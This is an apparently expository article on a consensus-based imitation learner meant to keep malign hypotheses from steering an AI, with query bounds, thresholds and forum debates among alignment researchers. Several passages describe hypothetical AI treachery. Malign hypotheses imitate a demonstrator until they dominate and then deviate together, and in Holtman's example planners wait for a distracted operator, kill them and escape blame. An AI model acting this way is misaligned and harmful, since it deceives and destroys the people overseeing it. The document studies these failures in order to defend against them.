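The two sides are equal when all the θs are the same. Taking expected values and applying Theorem 1 shows that the expected sum is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3). The paper reaches the same result through Jensen's inequality. The expected number of queries in the first t steps has the same upper bound. The exponent can't be lowered without further assumptions, because a malign hypothesis whose shift is about t^(−1/3) can survive for about t steps, as the plant example suggests, and the query probabilities it causes over that time add up to an amount proportional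 to t^(2/3).

Theorem 4 states the result as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the histories that the learner produces, of the logarithm of the ratio above. Given E*, and with α below w,

KL over t steps ≤ S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

The corrections involving α/w again come from assuming E*. The bound grows with t, but more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step tends to zero. When Christiano asked how much training data it would take to bring the divergence over whole trajectories down to a chosen level, Cohen answered that no amount of data would make his bound approach zero. But a finite divergence of the learner from the demonstrator does rule out events that only the learner would cause, though there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause.

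### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

An average over histories can hide a disaster in one of them. Theorem 5 deals with a single bad event B within the first t steps. Let P_d be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and P_L the probability that the learner is in charge, B happens and the truth stays in the consensus set. Then

P_L ≤ t²S / [ log( t²S / (27 P_d) ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / (3 P_d^(1/3)) ) ]³

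This bound goes to zero as P_d does, but extremely slowly, because P_d appears only inside logarithms. In the paper's outline of the proof, the expected sum of the θs grows as t², but the derivation gives t^(2/3), and cubing that produces the t² in the formula.

The bound is weak because Theorem 1 limits only the expected total of θ³ over all histories, and an unlikely event may consist of just those histories in which querying lasts far longer than expected. In the example of the six quick drains, the malign hypothesis's odds triple each time the operator answers a query with a quick drain, so the run that bursts the pipe also keeps the malign hypothesis in the set.

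Cohen and colleagues wanted a theorem of this kind because earlier work assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be, whereas people keep truly devastating events very unlikely. They argue that an event's probability rising from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than one rising from a billionth to 1%. Their formula doesn't rule out the second rise. Even with the most favourable constants it allows, over a thousand steps the demonstrator's probability has to be below about 10^(−180) before the bound on the learner's probability drops below 1. The one-step bound does better in ordinary cases. Each step can at most double a probability, so P_L is never more than 2^t times P_d, and this limit is tighter until t is about three times S. Theorem 5 describes what happens in the limit. Protection is firmest for events that the demonstrator would never cause, whose probability stays at zero as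 long as the truth remains in the set.

### A trial at the travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the learner on a simulated travel agency with three clients. At each step, at most one client needs a restaurant: the first with probability 1/4, and the second and third with probability 1/16 each. The agent answers yes or no on four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and each feature, a hypothesis puts the probability of "yes" at 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² hypotheses, or about half a million.

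Each client compares all the recommendations so far with the probabilities the client wants, and quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommendation lacks one.

With α set to 10^(−14), the learner made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. Somebody needs a restaurant at about 12,300 of those steps, so the learner handled roughly 96% of the requests alone. The clients are a reasonable test for the tilt because they look for the kind of departure from the agent's probabilities that the tilt would produce. In these runs, the tilt was never large enough for them to notice.

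One run shows how cautious the rule is. After a thousand steps, for one combination of features for the second client, the best-supported hypothesis gave a probability of 0.22, and others in the consensus set gave values from 0.11 to 0.44. The learner used the lowest of these, 0.11. One hypothesis that gave this value had only about one four-millionth of the weight for that client, which was still far above α.

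The theorems can't explain this success. If all the hypotheses have equal prior weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The learner did far better than its guarantee, probably because every false hypothesis in the simulation is easy to expose. From the first evening, each one gives the wrong probabilities for at least one client, so ordinary queries steadily reduce its weight. A malign hypothesis that copied the agent perfectly until a chosen evening would have lost no weight by then.

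## Malign hypotheses that deviate one at a time

If the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner needs only one query to rule out a million malign hypotheses that all first deviate on the same evening, but it needs a million queries if each first deviates on a different evening.

### Christiano's hard case

Christiano turned this into a worst case in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A learner has N equally plausible hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator and faces N decisions, one per day, any of which could be catastrophic. One hypothesis is true and the other N − 1 are malign. On one day, which nobody knows in advance, all the malign hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other days, only one malign hypothesis deviates.

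Suppose five hypotheses, A to E, make predictions from Monday to Friday. On Monday A predicts one action and the other four predict another. On Tuesday B is the odd one out, on Wednesday C, and so on. If C is the true hypothesis and the other four are malign, they outnumber it on Wednesday and predict the catastrophe. On the other days the odd one out is malign and the majority is right. The split is four to one every day, so the learner can't tell from the split that Wednesday is the dangerous day.

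So the learner has to query on Monday, which eliminates A, and on Tuesday, which eliminates B. On Wednesday the demonstrator does what only C predicted, which eliminates D and E. If E had been the true hypothesis, the learner would have needed four queries. Christiano concluded that the learner must query on all N days. Cohen replied that the days stop being quite alike once some hypotheses have been eliminated, but he agreed about how the number of queries grows. The exact maximum is N − 1 queries, and the average is about N/2 if each hypothesis is equally likely to be true. Since w is 1/N here, the number of queries grows as 1/w.

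The example depends on the day when the majority is wrong. If the majority were always right, a learner could ignore lone dissenters and never make a mistake or need a query. Because of that day, a learner that skips the query on 1% of the days has a 1% chance of catastrophe. No other rule can be safe with far fewer queries, so the consensus rule isn't at fault for needing so many.

Christiano noted that researchers usually hope for a number of queries that grows with log(1/w), as the number of mistakes does for a weighted majority. He guessed that w for a realistic model of a person is below 2^(−10¹⁴), meaning the model takes more than a hundred trillion bits to specify. Logarithmic growth would then require about a hundred trillion yes-or-no answers, though one answer of many words can replace many of these. If the learner needed 1/w queries instead, that number would have thirty trillion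 digits.

### Deviation times and weight

One query eliminates a malign hypothesis that deviates alone, whatever its weight. Weight matters only because it can be divided among many hypotheses. Suppose the learner ignores every hypothesis with a prior weight below one in a million, and the malign hypotheses have a total weight of 1/100. If a single hypothesis has all of that weight, it wastes one query. If 10,000 hypotheses share it equally and each deviates on a different day, they waste 10,000 queries. That is the maximum, because a total weight of 1/100 allows at most 10,000 hypotheses at or above the cut-off.

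*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) generalizes this count. It considers a learner that answers yes-or-no questions, may abstain, and may make only a fixed number of mistakes. The extended Littlestone's dimension of a class of hypotheses is the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee. When no mistakes are allowed, this is the length of the longest series of questions in which the surviving hypotheses still disagree about each new question. Malign hypotheses with separate deviation times make this series as long as possible, because each answer eliminates only one of them.

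### Acting on a margin

Christiano thought a better bound would have to rely on malign hypotheses being unusual. Most wrong hypotheses are not aimed at causing a catastrophe, so a learner might not need to ask about every disagreement among them. Kosoy answered with an algorithm that skips some of these queries when there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and the hypotheses are deterministic.

The designers supply ε, an upper bound on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses, and δ, a lower bound on w. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 to get p₀, and of those that predict 1 to get p₁. It then follows three rules.

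- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it takes action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise it queries, and discards every hypothesis that mispredicted the answer.

The learner never rescales the weights, so their total shrinks as it discards hypotheses.

Cohen explained why the margin works. The malign hypotheses can add at most ε to either side, so a side that leads by more than ε would still lead without them. The learner therefore makes the same choice it would make using only the harmless hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that any predictor built only from harmless hypotheses is safe. She found this plausible but wanted a formal justification.

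This guarantee is weaker than strict consensus gives, because the true hypothesis no longer has a veto. If harmless but mistaken hypotheses lead by more than ε, the learner does something the demonstrator would not have done, and the designers have to hope that the mistake is harmless too. A larger ε preserves more of the veto. With ε at 0, the learner follows the weighted majority and asks only when there is a tie. With ε at 1, no lead is large enough, and the rule becomes strict consensus.

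### Counting the queries

Suppose ε is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, and δ is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

When the learner queries, the two sides differ in weight by at most ε, so the answer eliminates roughly half of the surviving weight. The weight starts at 1 or less, and about seven queries bring it down to the size of ε. This part of the query count is log₂(1/ε).

Once the surviving weight is below ε, neither side can lead by more than ε, and the learner acts only when all the survivors agree. From then on a query may eliminate just one hypothesis. But each survivor has a weight of at least δ, so there can be at most ε/δ of them, which is 2¹³. Altogether

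queries ≈ log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ = 7 + 8,192 = 8,199

Kosoy gave this as an approximation. After seven queries the surviving weight can still be almost 2ε, and a stricter count gives a maximum of 8,211 queries. Strict consensus with the same δ might face 2²⁰ hypotheses and make more than a million queries, so the margin cuts the worst case by a factor of about 128.

Nearly all of the remaining queries come from ε/δ. If the designers double ε as a precaution, they save one query in the first phase and add 8,192 in the second.

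Whoever sets ε may well want to choose a larger value to be safe, because an ε that is too small saves queries but makes the learner unsafe. Suppose ε is 2⁻⁷ but the malign hypotheses have a total weight of 0.02. After a few queries, the remaining hypotheses have a total weight of 0.03. The malign ones, with weight 0.02, predict that the operator of a chemical plant will open a valve, and the harmless ones, with weight 0.01, predict that she will keep it shut. The difference of 0.01 is more than ε, so the learner opens the valve. A strict consensus learner would have asked her, since the true hypothesis predicts that she will keep it shut.

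### Harmless steps in a harmful order

In an earlier comment, Kosoy considered assuming that it is safe to follow any harmless hypothesis at any step. She called this "cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Suppose there are two sound ways to run a reactor. One hypothesis predicts that the operator will close the vent and leave the heater off. Another predicts that she will leave the vent open and switch the heater on. The learner follows the first hypothesis, which has more weight, and closes the vent. A query about something else then eliminates that hypothesis, so the learner follows the second and switches on the heater. The second hypothesis has no rule for checking the vent, because the vent is always open under its plan. The reactor is now heating with its vent shut, which would not have happened under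 either plan alone.

The algorithm makes its assumption about whole predictors rather than single steps, which rules this case out. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy has high Kolmogorov complexity relative to the demonstrator. Even a program with access to the demonstrator's strategy would then need a lot of extra code to produce a dangerous one. A simplicity-weighted prior would give such strategies little weight, whichever hypotheses their steps came from. She also pointed out that an action by the user and the same action by a machine are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

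### Why early queries are cheap

Cohen thought Christiano's hard case was "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the heavy hypotheses to have predicted a different paragraph, rather than just one. As long as this continues, each observation eliminates a large share of the wrong hypotheses, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

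He wasn't convinced that this phase ever ends. But if it does, the remaining wrong hypotheses can all predict the demonstrator and are wrong only on purpose. The weight of the true hypothesis then depends on how it compares with the malign hypotheses, and no longer on the enormous number of merely bad ones.

Kosoy's formula has the same two phases. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ and the true one has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the designers know both numbers, the formula gives 990 queries for the first phase and 1,024 for the second. If the learner needed 1/w queries instead, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of queries can therefore stay manageable when the true hypothesis has a tiny prior weight, if the total weight of the malign hypotheses is nearly as small.

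Christiano accepted that learning would be logarithmic for a while, but he wanted a theorem about it, since the practical case for the learner would rest on that step. He also thought the logarithmic phase must end if there are any malign hypotheses, because any competent one would deviate less than once in any feasible amount of training. Cohen agreed that the claim needed formalizing, but he feared that the only way might be to "write out in math what I said in English, and name it Assumption 2".

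Cohen and colleagues make a similar suggestion in their paper, also informally. The learner could begin with a run of consecutive queries, and the designers could then treat the posterior weights as a new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half confidently predict another, a single query nearly doubles the weight of the truth, and a series of such queries raises it exponentially. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which one hypothesis disagrees with the truth at the first step, another at the second, and so on, and the weight of the truth rises very slightly at each step.

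Initial training can thus shorten the logarithmic phase, but it does little about malign hypotheses that deviate only later, because they lose no weight relative to the truth while they match it.

### The cost with a random demonstrator

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's algorithm settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, he guessed ε²/δ² but gave no derivation. In the numerical example, that would be about 67 million queries instead of 8,000.

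A proven result for a related problem is less alarming. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, study a learner that predicts a random sequence using K models of equal prior weight, one of which is true. The learner computes an upper limit on its own error. If the limit is below a chosen tolerance, it predicts with the weighted average of its models, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Apart from a constant factor, the number of times it says so is at most

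(K / tolerance) × ln(K / probability of failure)

With 8,192 models and both the tolerance and the probability of failure at 0.01, this comes to about 11 million. The count grows slightly faster than K. Lattimore and colleagues add that this is a worst case, reached only when a single model differs from the average at each step. That happens on most days in Christiano's example.

Their result doesn't refute his conjecture, because their problem is easier in two ways. Their learner sees the next symbol at every step, even after making a prediction, while a consensus learner sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries. Their learner's predictions may also be wrong by up to the tolerance, and a malign hypothesis could keep its shifts below that.

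The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove for their own learner is much weaker than either figure. Their limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities contains the factors 1/α³ and 1/w, and α must be below w, so the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. For deterministic hypotheses with two actions and a w of 2⁻²⁰, the theorem allows about 6 × 10²⁵ queries, although about a million are enough by elimination alone. The paper calls this dependence a weakness. Cohen had told Christiano that the number of queries needed was "certainly no better" than 1/w and that his proven bound was worse.

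### How large is ε/δ?

If ε/δ is around 8,000, a patient operator could answer every query. But Christiano gave "significant probability" to a ratio of at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). A demonstrator answering a billion queries a second would need 40 trillion years to answer that many. No learner would run that long, so in practice the learner might keep querying at nearly every step.

Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is shorter than a malign one and so has more weight. His argument, like the objection that Xu considers, was that a malign program needs extra code for deviating. Removing that code would leave a shorter program that predicts the demonstrator correctly.

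Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. For example, a program might run a short program X, treat the output as a new program, and run that. If the new program simulates a person, its code may be extremely long. The simulation is then part of the computation but takes more bits to write down than the whole program does. A malign program might likewise arrive at its model of the demonstrator by reasoning, without containing the model from the start.

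Cohen's argument would still succeed if an honest program could use the same reasoning. Christiano thought this was the hard part of the problem, and he spent most of his own time on it. He added that if an honest program could do this, inner alignment would need no further solution, because the simplest hypothesis would be safe to follow. Cohen accepted this. He expected the simplest hypothesis to be honest, and he worked on the consensus learner in case he was wrong.

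Cohen also tried to show that the opposite view leads to a regress. Suppose some malign hypothesis tends to end up with more weight than the true hypothesis that generates the data. If that malign hypothesis generated the data instead, a second one should overtake it by the same reasoning, then a third should overtake the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the first malign hypothesis wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which lets it identify the demonstrator sooner, and that there is no reason for the same improvement to be available twice. His answer blocks the regress only if the learner's prior leaves that much room for improvement.

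Christiano then argued that if a model of the demonstrator takes a trillion bits, a malign program could be 100 bits shorter than the true one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign programs were any closer in length. Under a simplicity-weighted prior, a 100-bit advantage gives the malign program 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true one.

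Cohen pointed out that stopping even such a program takes only one query, but Christiano replied that there would be many such programs. Anybody can lengthen a program by adding any of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so an advantage of 100 bits implies about 2¹⁰⁰ malign variants that weigh at least as much as the truth. Cohen wondered whether adding the bits would carry some overhead. It might, but ten bits of overhead would still leave 2⁹⁰ variants.

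The variants use up that many queries only if the added bits make them deviate at different times. If the bits do nothing, all the variants deviate at the same moment and one query eliminates them. If the bits set the moment of deviation, 40 bits are enough to pick out any one of a trillion steps. So a different malign hypothesis could deviate at each step of any realistic lifetime, though this doesn't show that malign hypotheses would choose to spread out.

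Anyone who doubts that simplicity-weighted priors are malign, as nostalgebraist does in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, has no reason to expect a ratio near 2¹⁰⁰. Kosoy initially thought a large ratio would be self-defeating. If the world's laws became much shorter when written as part of a malign simulation, she argued, people should conclude that they are living in one, and they would have bigger problems than AI risk. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the shortest program that predicts well may be one that reasons about which parts of the world matter for prediction, even if the world itself doesn't work that way. Kosoy later marked her argument as wrong.

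### Changing the prior

Kosoy conceded that a malign hypothesis could save many bits on "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that turns a description of the world into the learner's observations. This saving later helped to change Wyeth's mind.

She therefore proposed, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a prior that makes long bridge rules cheap for everybody. To draw a hypothesis from it, one would

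1. draw a program from the Solomonoff prior, to serve as the physics;
2. draw a number n from a simple distribution that favours large values;
3. draw at random a finite automaton with n states, which is a simple machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between its states;
4. pass the program's output through the automaton, which serves as the bridge rule.

Every hypothesis now gets a large automaton, so a malign hypothesis gains little from needing a smaller automaton. The new prior differs from the Solomonoff prior only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore. But as Kosoy observed, the advantage of the malign hypotheses is also "merely" a constant factor. She hoped to prove that two agents using this prior in the same universe, with roughly the same information, would reach similar conclusions.

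Christiano had once tried something like this and had run into a problem with "giant" universes that carry out every possible computation. A hypothesis could take such a universe as its physics, which adds almost nothing to its length, and use its free bridge rule to select any computation. Kosoy replied that her bridge rules are not free in that sense. Using the bridge rule to select the program makes the hypothesis far less likely. Selecting a program of n bits requires a particular automaton of at least about n states, and a random automaton with m states contains it with probability about m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, that is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, while the Solomonoff prior would have given the program about 10⁻³⁰.

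This seems to answer the particular objection, but Christiano had a larger worry. He was "kind of scared" of any approach in which one overlooked flaw gives an attacker an opening, and bridge rules are only one of the ways in which a universal prior is predictably bad. Its designers also have to choose a programming language and decide how an observer should reason about being that observer. Christiano preferred to make the learner reason at least as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If the attacker notices that some decisions matter more than others and simulates only those, the learner should notice this too and adjust its beliefs.

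Kosoy doubted that every flaw in the prior gives attackers an advantage, because a bias favours attackers from universes that fit it. Those attackers will tend to share the bias and to target universes like their own, so they compete less well with the true hypothesis in ours. Most biases would then change ε and δ by similar factors and leave ε/δ about the same. Christiano remained unsure how close to the right prior the designers would have to get before ε/δ became manageable.

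## A malign majority that displaces the true hypothesis

Malign hypotheses can't outvote the true hypothesis in a consensus learner, even if there are ten billion of them with nearly all the posterior weight, because a single disagreement blocks an action. But the learner checks only the hypotheses in its consensus set, so the true hypothesis can't block anything if it isn't in the set.

The learner can't avoid this by consulting every hypothesis. In a class as large as all programs, some program always fits the record so far and predicts something absurd next, so the learner would query at every step. The threshold α has to exclude such programs without excluding the true hypothesis.

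A single malign hypothesis can displace the truth from the set if it is heavy enough. The second-heaviest hypothesis is in the set only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the top two. If α is 10⁻⁴, the truth is excluded when a malign hypothesis is more than 9,999 times as heavy. Someone remarked in the forum debate that a malign hypothesis with n times the truth's weight takes only one query to stop, rather than n, but this is correct only while n is below about 1/α. If a malign program were 100 bits shorter than the true one, as Christiano thought possible, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ to keep the truth in the set.

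### Ten billion planners and a hammer

Many equally weighted hypotheses can also displace the true one. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His hypotheses are planners that share one accurate model of the world. Each planner has its own reward function and outputs the action that earns the most reward in the long run. One planner matches the demonstrator, and the rest are malign.

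The demonstrator works alone with the learner and can smash it with a big hammer if it misbehaves. The shared model of the world includes the hammer, so the best action under every reward function is the one the demonstrator expects. The model also predicts a moment when the demonstrator will be distracted enough for the learner to kill them with a single action and escape blame. Killing the demonstrator helps with almost any goal, so every malign planner outputs that action at that moment, and their outputs diverge only afterwards.

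Suppose there are 10¹⁰ hypotheses, each with a prior weight of 10⁻¹⁰. They all predict the demonstrator correctly until the fatal moment, so their weights stay equal, and the nth hypothesis in the ranking has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. With α at 10⁻⁴, the consensus set therefore contains the first 10,000. If the learner ranks equal hypotheses in random order, the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it isn't, all the hypotheses in the set agree, and the learner kills the demonstrator without making a query.

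With α at 10⁻¹¹ (Holtman's comment omits the minus sign), the set contains all ten billion hypotheses, including the true one. The learner queries, and the demonstrator does something other than what the malign hypotheses predicted, so that one answer eliminates them all. Holtman concluded that the rule for choosing the set was "doing a lot of heavy lifting". He accepted that Cohen's approach provably solves the inner alignment problem when α is below 1/N, at least for some meanings of that term.

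The two learners behave identically until the fatal moment. All the hypotheses agree until then, so neither learner makes a query, and the operators can't tell from the learner's record that α is too high.

### Mistakes that leave no evidence

Cohen told Holtman that malign hypotheses lose their weight when they turn out to be wrong. But the learner updates weights only when it queries, and it doesn't query when the consulted hypotheses agree. If the 10,000 consulted hypotheses kept agreeing, the learner could take one wrong action after another without any of them losing weight.

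In Holtman's example, the hypotheses disagree after the killing, so the learner queries the demonstrator, who is already dead. Every query returns a null action, so the learner gradually discards the hypotheses that predict anything else and eventually does nothing. Holtman pointed out that, by the paper's definitions, this might count as successful imitation of a demonstrator whose policy had always been to get killed. A policy is a rule for responding to any history, including histories in which the learner has killed the person it was imitating.

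Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee correct imitation in this case, because their Theorem 3 requires α to be below w. Theorem 1 has no such requirement, so its limit on how often the learner asks holds even when the learner is following the wrong hypotheses.

### Why the truth rarely loses its place

Theorem 2 limits the chance that the truth ever leaves the set:

P(the true hypothesis is in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

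The proof tracks z, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true hypothesis and starts at 1/w. The set always includes any hypothesis with a weight of at least α, so the true hypothesis can drop out only if z rises above 1/α.

1. When the learner acts alone, no weights change, so z stays the same.

2. When the learner queries, the demonstrator takes action a with probability d(a). Let M(a) be the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to a, weighted by their posterior weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the truth by d(a)/M(a), so it multiplies z by M(a)/d(a).

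3. The expected value of this factor is the sum of d(a) × M(a)/d(a) over the actions that the demonstrator might take. The d(a) terms cancel and leave the sum of M(a), which is at most 1. So z never rises on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

4. A supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K times its starting value. To get from 1/w to 1/α, z has to grow by a factor of w/α, so the chance of this is at most α/w.

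Likewise, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair casino has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, they could make money on average by stopping at $100.

In the chemical plant example, the tank's true probabilities of draining slowly or quickly are 0.7 and 0.3, while the malign hypothesis predicts 0.1 and 0.9. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, z is 2. When the learner asks, a slow drain raises the true hypothesis's weight to 7/8 and lowers z to 8/7, while a quick drain lowers that weight to 1/4 and raises z to 4. The average is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 4 = 2, so z is unchanged on average. With α at 0.001, the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out is at most 1 in 500, however many steps the learner takes.

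Malign hypotheses can't get around the limit by spreading their predictions over many outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the true hypothesis has half the weight. The other half is split equally among 1,024 malign hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of the next ten choices. After ten queries, exactly one of them has been right every time. Its weight relative to the truth has grown by a factor of 1,024, from 1/1,024 to 1, so the truth still has half the total.

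### Waiting for a majority

Evan Hubinger described another attack in the same discussion. Malign hypotheses that start with more weight than the true hypothesis imitate the demonstrator perfectly until they have so much of the posterior weight that the learner no longer consults the true one, and then they all deviate. Cohen answered that this never happens if α is low enough, and that it will happen soon if α is too high.

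Imitating the truth for longer doesn't help malign hypotheses displace it, because perfect imitation leaves the ratio between their weight and the truth's unchanged. Only the inaccurate hypotheses lose weight. Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 10⁻⁶, the malign hypotheses with 10⁻³ altogether, and inaccurate hypotheses with the rest. Once the inaccurate ones are gone, the malign hypotheses have almost all the weight, but the truth has risen to about 10⁻³. If α is 10⁻⁴, the truth may not have been in the set at the start, but it is certain to be in it now.

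A malign hypothesis can gain on the truth only by making a different prediction and getting lucky, and Theorem 2 limits how often that works. It never works when the demonstrator is deterministic, because the truth then gives every observed action a probability of 1, which no other hypothesis can beat. So if the truth starts in the set, it stays there.

### The price of a low threshold

In Holtman's example, w is 10⁻¹⁰, so an α of 10⁻¹¹ makes α/w equal to 0.1. His demonstrator is deterministic, so the true hypothesis stays in the set anyway. With a random demonstrator, Theorem 2 would guarantee only a 90% chance of that. A 99.9% guarantee would require an α of 10⁻¹³.

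Theorem 1's limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities shows what this costs. With two actions and an α of 10⁻¹¹, the limit is

2 × (24 × 10¹⁰ + 12) × 10³³ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴

| α | Hypotheses consulted in Holtman's example | Guarantee from Theorem 2 | Limit from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | none | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | at least 90% | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10⁻¹³ | 10¹⁰ | at least 99.9% | 4.8 × 10⁵⁰ |

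Suppose the designers will accept a probability f of losing the true hypothesis. Then α has to be f × w, and the limit for two actions is about 48/(w⁴f³), so making f ten times smaller makes the limit a thousand times larger.

A query probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ doesn't restrict the learner until it has taken at least that many steps. The actual number of queries may be far lower, and in Holtman's example a single query is enough. But for a random demonstrator, Cohen and colleagues offer no better general bound. A low α also requires more computation, because the learner must compute the predictions of ten billion hypotheses at each step instead of ten thousand.

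Cohen and colleagues say they can't give general guidance on estimating w, because it depends on the prior. An estimate that is too low leads to extra queries, which the operators will notice. But an estimate that is too high can leave the truth out of the set, and the operators may not notice this until the malign hypotheses deviate.

Holtman considered keeping α high and designing a prior that favours the truth. A prior that favours short programs wouldn't do this in his example, since many reward functions are shorter than the demonstrator's. In earlier work on a simpler problem, he found that random exploration could make the unwanted models much longer than the wanted ones under any encoding, but he saw no immediate way to extend this to malign hypotheses. He was somewhat more hopeful about a learner that only has to make paperclips the way people do than about one that has to maximize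 human values.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The proof of Theorem 2 depends on the cancellation in step 3, which works only if the true hypothesis gives each action exactly the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Without realizability, the learner has at best a roughly correct honest hypothesis (one that isn't malign). If this hypothesis gives action a the probability p(a), a query that returns a multiplies the hypothesis's z by M(a)/p(a). The demonstrator takes a with probability d(a), which doesn't cancel with p(a) when the two differ, so z can rise on average.

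Suppose the correct probability of a slow drain at the plant is 0.7. The best honest hypothesis predicts 0.6, and the only one that predicts 0.7 is malign and will deviate later. Each query increases the odds in favour of the malign hypothesis by about 2.2% (the geometric mean). If the two start with equal weight and α is 0.001, the honest hypothesis typically drops out after about 320 queries. The two predictions differ by 0.1, so the learner queries at one step in ten, and this takes about 3,200 steps. Only the malign hypothesis then remains in the set, so the learner stops querying and does whatever that hypothesis predicts.

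A low α gives much less protection here. If the truth is in the class, lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻¹¹ makes the chance of losing it through bad luck a hundred million times smaller. But against a rival that is steadily more accurate, the same change keeps the honest hypothesis in the set for about 1,170 queries instead of 320. If its predictions never improve, it will eventually leave the set at any α above zero.

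Cohen and colleagues admit that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real one. They leave approximate realizability to later research, but think it plausible that if the best approximation in the class makes certain bad events unlikely, the learner will too. The example suggests that this needs another condition, since the honest hypothesis could make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wished and still drop out of the set before the disaster arose. It stays in the set only if the total loss from its errors over all queries is within the limit set by α.

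### Being out-guessed

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had raised the same difficulty in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He argued that the consensus rule needs a strong form of realizability, in which malign hypotheses never "out-guess" the honest one. Otherwise, the learner might drop the honest hypothesis, and the malign ones could then agree on a wrong answer. Demski thought this unrealistic because no realistic hypothesis "has all the answers".

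Cohen's point that a learner can simply be bigger than its demonstrator didn't persuade Demski, who estimated how many hypotheses a learner would need for one to be an exact copy of his brain. Even if his brain had only 100 neurons, with ten meaningfully different configurations each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Running them all would take 10¹⁰⁰ times the processing power of a human brain.

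Cohen replied that he had meant "realistic in theory", because a model of the demonstrator doesn't have to include the learner's own computer. He didn't expect that anyone could run every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. He also wasn't sure what out-guessing meant. In his view, the rule needs only that malign hypotheses don't have much more posterior weight than honest ones, and Theorem 2 covers the learner's whole lifetime rather than each moment separately. This answers the worry that a rival might be lucky, but not the worry that it might be better informed, because the theorem assumes that the truth is in the class.

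Demski illustrated this with a learner that imitates a woman called Sally, who has many unrelated opinions on subjects such as flowers, butter and salt. No hypothesis gets all of them right from the start. An honest hypothesis, Ted, predicts her opinions on flowers well, and a malign one, Jerry, predicts her opinions on butter well. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life. Suppose Ted gives each of her choices about butter a probability of 10% and Jerry gives it 50%. If they start with equal weight, three such choices reduce Ted's share to less than 1%, so with α at 0.01, Ted drops out of the set. If the other honest hypotheses have also dropped out, the malign ones can deviate together.

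Cohen answered that there should be both an honest and a malign hypothesis that predict Sally well on butter, and another such pair for flowers. A change of subject would then favour neither side, and the outcome would still depend on the relative weight of honest and malign hypotheses. He conceded that a practical system, which can't search every reasonable hypothesis, might fail to find the honest one in a pair.

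Demski also objected that without realizability there may be no single best hypothesis, since which one is best can keep changing forever. Cohen accepted this for an infinite lifetime and a fixed, finite class. He said that over a finite lifetime, the hypothesis that ends up best can't have had a vanishingly small weight at any point, because it would have struggled to recover. α therefore only needs to be low enough to include that hypothesis throughout. He also expected an intelligent system to combine what it had learned about butter and flowers into a new hypothesis.

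The argument about finite lifetimes helps only if the hypothesis that ends up best is honest. An honest hypothesis that has dropped out of the set may not recover, because its weight still changes at queries but it can't cause one. If the hypotheses still in the set agree about flowers, the learner won't ask Sally about flowers, and Ted can't regain weight by being right about them.

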